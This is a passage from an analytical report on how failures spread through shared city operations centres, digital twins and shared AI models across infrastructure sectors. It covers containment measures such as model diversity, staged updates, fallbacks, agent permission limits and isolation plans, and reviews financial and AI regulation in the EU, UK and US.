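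Losing a coordination centre matters most in an emergency, when its own power and telephone lines are also most likely to fail. Suppose a centre has a 1% chance of being out of action on an ordinary day, but a 10% chance on each of the ten stormiest days of the year. It would be available on almost 99% of days, yet the city would lose it during a severe storm about once a year.

In Dehradun, the same event could affect both the city's command centre and its backup. The command centre shares a building with the state's main data centre. The building is in an earthquake zone, and flash floods threatened the area in 2021 and 2023. The command centre opened without a disaster recovery site, a second location that could take over its computing. Officials also let the security certificates of its 14 applications expire in February 2023, and five of those applications had changed since their last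 audit.

#### Attacks on city and state computers

In October 2024, malware infected Uttarakhand's data centre. Officials shut down the whole centre as a precaution, which took 186 government websites offline, including the land registry and the chief minister's helpline (NDTV). The malware had infected only 11 of 1,378 virtual machines, according to Beyond Identity's *Malware attack on state data center in India puts some citizen services*. It isn't clear whether Dehradun's command centre, in the same building, also stopped working.

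The attackers who hit Uttarakhand government websites with ransomware had first broken into a disaster recovery site in Bengaluru, an official said in 63SATS's *Ransomware Attack on Uttarakhand Govt Websites Traced to Bengaluru DR Centre Breach* (2024). A distant backup site protects against earthquakes and floods, but a poorly secured connection to it can let an attacker into the main site.

After an attack on 15 August 2022, Rio's technology company took its entire digital environment offline as a precaution (IplanRio's *Relatório Anual da Gestão* (2024)). As at Colonial Pipeline, this stopped services that the attackers might never have reached. The official gazette and the electronic invoicing system returned within days, and most systems were available by the end of the year. The company's summary of the attack doesn't mention the city's operations centre (COR).

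In February 2021, criminals encrypted data on 27 servers at Pimpri-Chinchwad's smart-city office, causing losses of about 50 million rupees (Punekar News, *Hackers Attack Smart City Office Servers*, 2021). The city said it had lost no data and paid no ransom (Dissent, *Ransomware attack on Pimpri Chinchwad Smart City servers managed by Tech Mahindra*, 2021). It is unclear from that statement whether any service stopped.

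These cases show that a failure at one shared computing site can take many government services offline at once, which is a common-mode failure, but none shows a fault passing through an operations centre from one infrastructure sector to another.

### Wrong data, outdated twins and side effects

A centre can also cause harm while it is running, by giving several services the same wrong information. For instance, if a traffic sensor failed and Dehradun's map showed the road as empty, an ambulance crew and a bus company might both choose that road when it was jammed. It would be safer for the map to show no data for the road, because staff would know to check.

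A second source of data is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. Rio's COR sends planned road closures to the navigation app Waze and receives drivers' reports in return, more than 750,000 a day in 2014. Its staff use the density of those reports to check how serious an incident is. If someone entered a closure on the wrong street, Waze would divert drivers, who could cause a jam elsewhere and report it accurately. The COR's staff might then send traffic officers to the jam without realising that their own mistake caused it. An error can therefore spread even through a system that only shows data, because the public acts on what it sees.

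A digital twin can mislead its users when the real networks change and nobody updates the model. Suppose 5% of the links between assets change each year. After five years without updates, the twin would still have $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the links right. But a cascade of three steps depends on three links, and the chance that the twin has all three right is only

$$0.77^3 \approx 46\%.$$

This assumes that the changes are spread evenly, and it doesn't count new links that the twin lacks. When a twin is used for planning, people have time to check its results on site before building a flood wall, but they would have much less time if it guided repairs during a storm.

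Commands can also affect services other than the one they are meant for. If software closed a flooded road to protect drivers, it might also block the lorry taking diesel to a hospital's generator. This could happen even if the command was correct as traffic management and every traffic light worked. Because so many other services need the roads, a centre that controls only the traffic lights could affect health care or telecommunications.

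City Brain's ambulance routing comes close to a real command path between services, because information from an emergency call determines the route and the same system controls traffic lights. If the system automatically changes the lights to clear that route, no separate traffic controller has to accept the address first. A wrong address would then make it clear the wrong roads and might delay a fire engine elsewhere, though the harm would probably be local and brief.

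Unusual events would test these systems most. According to the ITU's case study, the Beijing system is still limited by the completeness and accuracy of its data and by its response to exceptional conditions. Software that works well in an ordinary rush hour might do badly in a flood, when sensors fail and traffic patterns are unfamiliar.

### What AI added in 2025 and 2026

So far, AI has mostly helped such centres notice things. Prefeitura do Rio (2025) describes IRIS, an AI system run by the city's surveillance agency, CIVITAS, that recognises faces, reads number plates with missing characters and detects unusual crowds. The agency also draws on data from 20 city departments. In January 2026 CIVITAS moved into the COR's building, where its equipment fills almost an entire floor, and its team of analysts grew from 38 to 110 (Prefeitura do Rio (2026)). The move brings police support and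 city operations closer together, but a fire or power failure in that building could now disrupt both.

Rio's water company, Águas do Rio, runs a separate operations centre. By August 2026 it had added AI that monitors the voltage and current of its motors, learns how each one normally behaves and flags signs of wear or overheating (Correio da Manhã (2026)). The head of the centre said the AI supports decisions alongside other technologies. Its role is closer to recommending actions than to controlling equipment, and it covers only the water sector.

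Beijing's upgraded traffic system uses AI to analyse traffic and adjust signals as conditions change, according to U4SSC (2026), a UN initiative on smart cities. The commands it issues are to traffic lights, as City Brain's had been for years.

*Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) proposes agents that act as intermediaries between people and a city's many systems, and describes how several could work together across services. It also describes the field as being at an early stage. Such an agent could find real connections between services but also false ones, and a centre that already receives every service's data would give it many chances to find both.

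Demand for such tools may grow after disasters. On 30 July 2026, after winds of more than 100 km/h brought greater Rio to a standstill, officials from Rio and neighbouring Niterói met researchers to discuss how AI and shared data could reduce the risks (FGV).

### Dependencies that no operator can see alone

The case for these systems is that each operator knows its own network but not what its neighbours need from it. In Texas in 2021, for example, grid companies cut power to gas facilities that weren't on their lists of critical customers. In Baltimore in 2001, firefighters didn't know that fibre-optic cables ran through the burning tunnel. In Ohio in 2003, the regional coordinator lacked readings that would have revealed the trouble sooner. Better shared information could have helped in all three cases, without joint control of equipment.

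A cross-sector twin could show an electricity company which other services depend on its substations. In a hypothetical case, the company can afford to protect only one of two substations, each with a 2% chance of flooding in a given year. The first supplies 8,000 homes and the second 5,000, so the company would choose the first. But the second also powers a pumping station that has no backup generator and provides water to another 20,000 homes.

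| Substation protected | Homes still at risk of losing a service | Expected number affected per year |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 25,000 | 500 |
| The second | 8,000 | 160 |

If it used only its own data, the company would make the worse choice. The water company might also miss the danger, because it may know that its pumps need electricity but not that the substation is likely to flood.

CReDo is a good test of this argument because it joined real companies' data for this purpose. Three operators built a joint model despite competing priorities and confidentiality, and they have stayed involved. The successor project, CReDo+, has added Thames Water and Britain's National Energy System Operator and is moving to large-scale trials, according to UK Power Networks' *Digital twins aim to uncover ‘Climate Crisis’ impact on national infrastructure*.

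The evidence that the CReDo twin reduces harm is weaker. Frontier Economics used a simulation to estimate the twin's benefits and return on investment, and did not measure damage before and after operators used it. The twin depends on knowing when equipment will fail. CReDo's team got useful failure models by interviewing staff who knew the equipment, but this took too much time and expertise to repeat on a large scale, according to the *SIF Discovery Round 2 Close Down Report Document* (2024). The team planned a simpler tool, such as a questionnaire, that specialists could use to build the models themselves.

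Heat is an even harder problem. In 2022, temperatures in Anglian Water's region reached 40.3 °C, and many water assets across the country failed or needed emergency cooling. According to Anglian Water's *CReDo*, operators are only beginning to understand how extreme heat damages individual assets, and know even less about how those failures spread between utilities. A digital twin can show a cascade only if someone has recorded the links between assets and has a reasonable idea of what makes each one fail.

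A stronger test would use a past storm or flood. Researchers could give the twin only the data available beforehand, use it to predict which services would fail, and compare its predictions with what happened and with each company's own forecast. If the twin correctly predicted failures spreading between sectors that the separate forecasts missed, that would be direct evidence that the shared view helps.

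### When a centre becomes a path between sectors

When a centre can issue commands in one sector based on data from another, an error can cross between them without anyone at the second operator having to accept it. Of the four cases, only City Brain and India's centres have software that commands equipment, and that equipment is traffic lights. Rio's COR can see the electricity company Light's power cuts, but Light's own control room runs the grid.

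A system that recommends actions can pass a failure from one service to another almost as directly as one that acts automatically if staff stop checking its recommendations, or if every screen in the room uses the same faulty data. A system that only shows data is a slower and less certain path, because staff in the second service must decide what to do, and their own instruments may contradict what it shows.

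Showing data would have provided much of the benefit in the historical cases, and errors spread most directly when a centre issues commands. A city can therefore get many of the advantages of a shared view without letting the centre control its utilities' equipment. Automatic commands might help when a disturbance spreads too fast for people to respond, but so far the cities have no recorded results from using them across electricity, water and telecommunications.

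## Ways to keep failures contained when models and agents are shared

Even if a city's utilities each control their own equipment, one failure can still affect several of them if they use the same AI model or give the same contractor's agent access to their systems. Using several models, staggering updates and keeping a fallback reduce $C$, the shared-cause term in $Np + C$. Narrow permissions, limits on an agent's actions, automatic stops and isolation plans reduce $p$, the share of failures that spread.

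### A second model

In the five-sector example with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a shared event stops all five sectors about once in a thousand years. Suppose that event is an error in model A, which all five use, and that two of them switch to model B. Each model has a 0.1% chance per year of an error that stops every sector using it. If $m$ is the chance that B has such an error in a year when A does, the chance that all five sectors stop in a given year is roughly $0.001\,m$.

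| Chance that B fails when A does | Chance that all five sectors fail in a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 in 920,000 |

(The last row also counts years in which one model's error coincides with ordinary failures in the other sectors.)

At 60%, the second model prevents only two in five of the joint failures. The studies of correlated errors give reason to expect some overlap, but nobody has measured $m$ for infrastructure operators. Even if the two models are fully independent, the chance that a model error stops at least two sectors together doubles to 0.2% because either model can now go wrong, though each error stops fewer sectors.

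Alternatively, every operator could run both models and act only when they agree, so an error would get through only if both models made it. The operator would have to pay for both models and for staff to settle disagreements. If the models disagree on 5% of 200 daily decisions, staff would have ten to review each day. The check is worth little once staff routinely side with the model that is usually right.

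Two models on the same cloud host can still both stop if the host has an outage. Form3, a British payments company, says it avoids this by running its services on several cloud providers at once, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). EU clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, are also under pressure to diversify their cloud providers, as Alexander reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (2026). A second host protects against an outage, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers, because the same model would give the same answer on either host.

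### Staggered updates

A supplier can send a new version to one group of customers, watch for trouble, and only then send it to the next. Suppose it updates the five sectors a week apart, and each week there is a 90% chance that someone notices a bad update in time to stop the next stage. The average number of sectors hit is then

$$1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 \approx 1.1$$

instead of five. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for this kind of update after its failure in 2024.

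The last sector waits four weeks for each update, which gives attackers four weeks to exploit any security flaw the update fixes. Staggering also fails when a defect stays hidden. The Microsoft defect that disrupted email on 12 November 2026 dated from July, so a four-week rollout would probably have missed it. The 90% figure is also optimistic for later stages, because a fault that nobody noticed in the first week may be hard to notice in the second.

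### Tested fallbacks

Suppose each of the five sectors has a fallback that works 80% of the time. When a shared model stops, all five lose service only if every fallback fails, and the yearly chance of that is

$$0.001 \times 0.2^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about once in three million years. A second model that shares 60% of the first one's errors gave once in 1,700 years. Imperfect fallbacks can therefore do far more than an imperfect second model, although one sector in five would still fail on average.

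This depends on the fallbacks failing independently, which they wouldn't if all five sectors had stopped training people to run things by hand. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers assume permanent automation is close, training and career pipelines could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. Someone also has to switch to the fallback. Staff notice quickly when a model stops, but they may see no reason to switch when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

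Drills show whether a fallback works. *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a volunteer project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests a "Day Without Internet", on which an operator practises working manually. Drills take staff time and can cause an outage, so operators will probably hold them in mild weather and learn less about how the fallback would work in a storm.

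### Permissions and limits for agents

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. The system gets only the permissions it needs for its job and reaches its tools through an intermediary. People approve risky actions, and engineers keep a way to reverse changes. Thapa and colleagues think measures like these, which apply to the system around the model, usually achieve more than changes to the model alone.

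A tightly restricted agent does less work and interrupts people more often. If it asks for approval 60 times a day and staff refuse only one request a month, they may start approving requests without reading them, or widen the agent's permissions to stop the requests. Reversing a change also doesn't always undo the damage. For example, if a new pressure setting bursts a pipe, restoring the old setting won't repair the pipe.

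Limits on the rate and size of actions are useful because they work even when nobody has foreseen the error. If an agent may make $r$ changes an hour, each of at most $s$ megawatts, and staff need $t$ hours to notice a problem and stop it, the agent can shift at most

$$r\,s\,t$$

megawatts by mistake. With six changes an hour, 5 megawatts each and two hours, that is 60 megawatts, which a large grid can absorb. But a hundred agents that each obey the limit could shift 6,000. Someone has to limit the total as well, and usually only the grid company can see it.

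The same limits also slow an agent down when a fast response would help. An operator could loosen them in the safe direction, for example by letting data centres cut demand quickly but raise it only slowly. But which direction is safe depends on the problem. In the 2025 Iberian blackout the voltage was too high, and a sudden cut in demand tends to push voltage up.

Human oversight has to suit the speed of the task. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* proposes four levels of oversight. Software would act alone on tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing loads within milliseconds. People would supervise routine operation and maintenance, approve each important step when restoring service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis.

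### Automatic stops

Stock markets have rules that stop trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. The pause gives people time to check what is happening before they or their software trade again.

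An infrastructure version of the 15-minute halt in share trading would have to stop the agents but leave the equipment running on settings known to be safe, because a hospital can't go without electricity for that long. For instance, a grid company might suspend all automatic load-shifting once agents had moved 300 megawatts into the same hour.

Automatic trading halts can backfire. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme. Some investors had probably sold faster because they feared the market would close before they could sell. Agents might also rush to act before a stop if they could see it coming.

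Stopping one part of a system can also disturb the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

### Isolation plans

An isolation plan sets out which connections an operator will cut and in what order, who may make that decision, and how the service will continue afterwards. It should block data and commands without interrupting the electricity, water or fuel that others need. In the five-sector branching model, lowering $R$ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the chance that one failure takes down all five sectors from 8% to 2%.

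While an operator isolates itself from outside systems, it loses outside forecasts, remote repairs and perhaps its customers' orders. To avoid these losses, staff may delay isolation until it is too late. They may also isolate so much that they cause the outage they feared, as Colonial Pipeline arguably did. Isolation plans also go out of date and may omit an agent that someone connected last month.

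The Fragile Foundations project suggests a more permanent form of isolation for small operators with few security staff: "if you can't protect it, disconnect it." Disconnecting removes the path a failure could take, but the operator also loses any benefit from the connection.

### AI as a means of containing failures

AI could also lower $N$ and $p$ by warning operators earlier, helping them coordinate and restoring service faster. Each of these has measured results, but none from a general-purpose agent working across sectors.

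Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that their AI model could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead, about as reliably as a leading global system could estimate them on the same day. That is enough warning to fill a generator's tank or move a mobile pump, but they tested the model on past floods and didn't measure how many failures the extra days would prevent.

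To restore power, many electricity distributors use software that locates a fault on a local line, opens the switches around it and reconnects other customers by a different route. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported that such systems had cut the number of customers interrupted in an outage by up to 45%, and the total time without power by up to 51%. Most of this software follows fixed rules, so these results are stronger evidence for fast automation than for AI.

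A 2025 trial in Phoenix tested coordination between a power company and a data centre. Software from the start-up Emerald AI slowed or postponed flexible computing jobs when electricity demand was high. It cut the power use of a cluster of 256 processors by 25% for three hours and still met the service standards for the jobs. The cluster was tiny compared with a modern data centre, and the test was planned in advance, unlike a real emergency.

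None of these benefits required an agent with control in two sectors. The flood model uses weather and river data, and the restoration software operates one company's switches. In Phoenix, the data centre received the grid's needs as a request, and its own software selected which jobs to slow. A wrong request could still have delayed some computing, but it couldn't have opened a circuit breaker.

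The best argument for giving an agent wider access is that some failures spread faster than two companies can talk. The companies can handle many of these failures by agreeing on a signal and a response beforehand. An agent would need authority at both companies only when they could not have agreed on a response in advance, mostly in unfamiliar situations. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* argues that AI does worst in these situations because they differ from its training data.

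That paper also recommends that people approve service restoration, which the distributors' software often does by itself. The recommendation and the practice are compatible if they apply at different scales. Reconnecting a few streets is routine and does little harm if it goes wrong, whereas a mistake in restarting a regional grid could black it out again.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, calls for the US government to support AI-based defences in control systems. Its 18 recommendations draw on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The report is a useful record of what practitioners want, but it doesn't measure whether the defences work.

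### Who oversees a shared supplier

Finance has the most developed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. The authorities start from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They can demand information from critical suppliers, inspect them, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties.

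European regulators' first Dora list of third-party suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies on it, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)). A developer may be hard to spot in the registers if banks get its model inside another company's product. European regulators may also have little power over American suppliers (Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026)).

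In Britain, the Bank of England and two other regulators began overseeing four cloud providers on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added five suppliers in November, none of them a dedicated AI developer. The regulators can look only at the suppliers' services to finance, not their wider operations, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If a bank and a water company depended on the same cloud service, these regulators would be responsible only for the risk to the bank.

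Financial firms already rely heavily on outside AI. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found third-party AI in 53% of UK financial firms' "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Nearly nine in ten large euro-area banks use generative AI (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). In the same article, European Central Bank President Christine Lagarde said that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. Regulators in other sectors face the same difficulty and have less information.

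Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go beyond finance to cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It would also introduce incident reports within 24 and 72 hours (Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026)). A UK government factsheet gives the example of a company that serves both water and energy operators from the same underlying computer systems. The two sectors' regulators would coordinate its designation. The House of Commons was considering the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)).

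This comes closest to a view across sectors, but the regulators first have to discover that they share a supplier. Because the bill is about cyber security, two utilities getting the same bad forecast from a model that works normally might not count as an incident.

The EU's AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in several sectors, including electricity, water and road traffic. It requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and, where relevant, to have built-in limits that the AI can't override. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, whatever sector their customers are in. But the Act doesn't give the office a register of which utilities, banks and railways depend on each model.

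In the United States, one test for designating a new critical sector is whether existing rules manage its risks adequately. The advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that AI qualifies as a new critical sector. ARI wants CISA to lead on cyber security, but SC Media notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have large roles in AI policy, which could make it hard to choose a lead agency.

No regulator seems to know the full role that any one AI supplier plays across all sectors. The Fragile Foundations project is trying to collect some of this information. Its volunteers are listing the suppliers that several essential services rely on and mapping which services depend on each other. They started on 3 September 2026, plan to finish on 10 December and will publish their findings afterwards. They are mainly concerned about attacks on small operators, but a list of shared suppliers would help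 with accidents too. A complete list would need protection because it would also help attackers.

### Whether new rules are premature

Opponents of new rules have a fair case based on the incident record. Van Eeten and colleagues thought that the short cascades in the Dutch data weakened the case for more intrusive oversight. The record for AI is even thinner, since nobody has documented an agent carrying a failure from one infrastructure sector to another. Rules based on guesses could also do harm. If approval were expensive, only a few suppliers might seek it, leaving more operators with the same model.

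Pendleton and colleagues reply that waiting could cost more. They recommend that federal and state governments and companies put resilience measures in place now, before AI is so deeply embedded that reversing course becomes difficult and prohibitively expensive. Their recommendations draw on good practice from the adoption of earlier technologies. They also think the current AI boom is strong enough to absorb the cost.

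The usual precedent is internet connections, which few utilities could now go back to working without. A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also uses this precedent.

The harm from waiting depends on what an operator would have to undo. Switching to another model supplier might take months, but rebuilding a trained workforce takes years. Suppose a water company spends £2 million a year to keep enough staff to run its pumps by hand, and rebuilding that ability after ten years without it would cost £60 million. Keeping the staff costs £20 million over the decade. On these invented figures, keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of having to rebuild is more than one in three, even without counting the harm from an outage in the meantime.

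The objection is weakest against rules that would produce the missing evidence. DORA requires financial firms to report serious incidents, and according to the first annual report, outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Nobody has a comparable figure for AI in water or electricity. Britain's government tabled an amendment on 19 October meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

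A narrower duty would meet much of that objection. Operators could report which AI suppliers their essential services depend on and any serious failure that AI contributed to. That would cost far less than licensing models, and a government could drop it later if the reports showed little to worry about.
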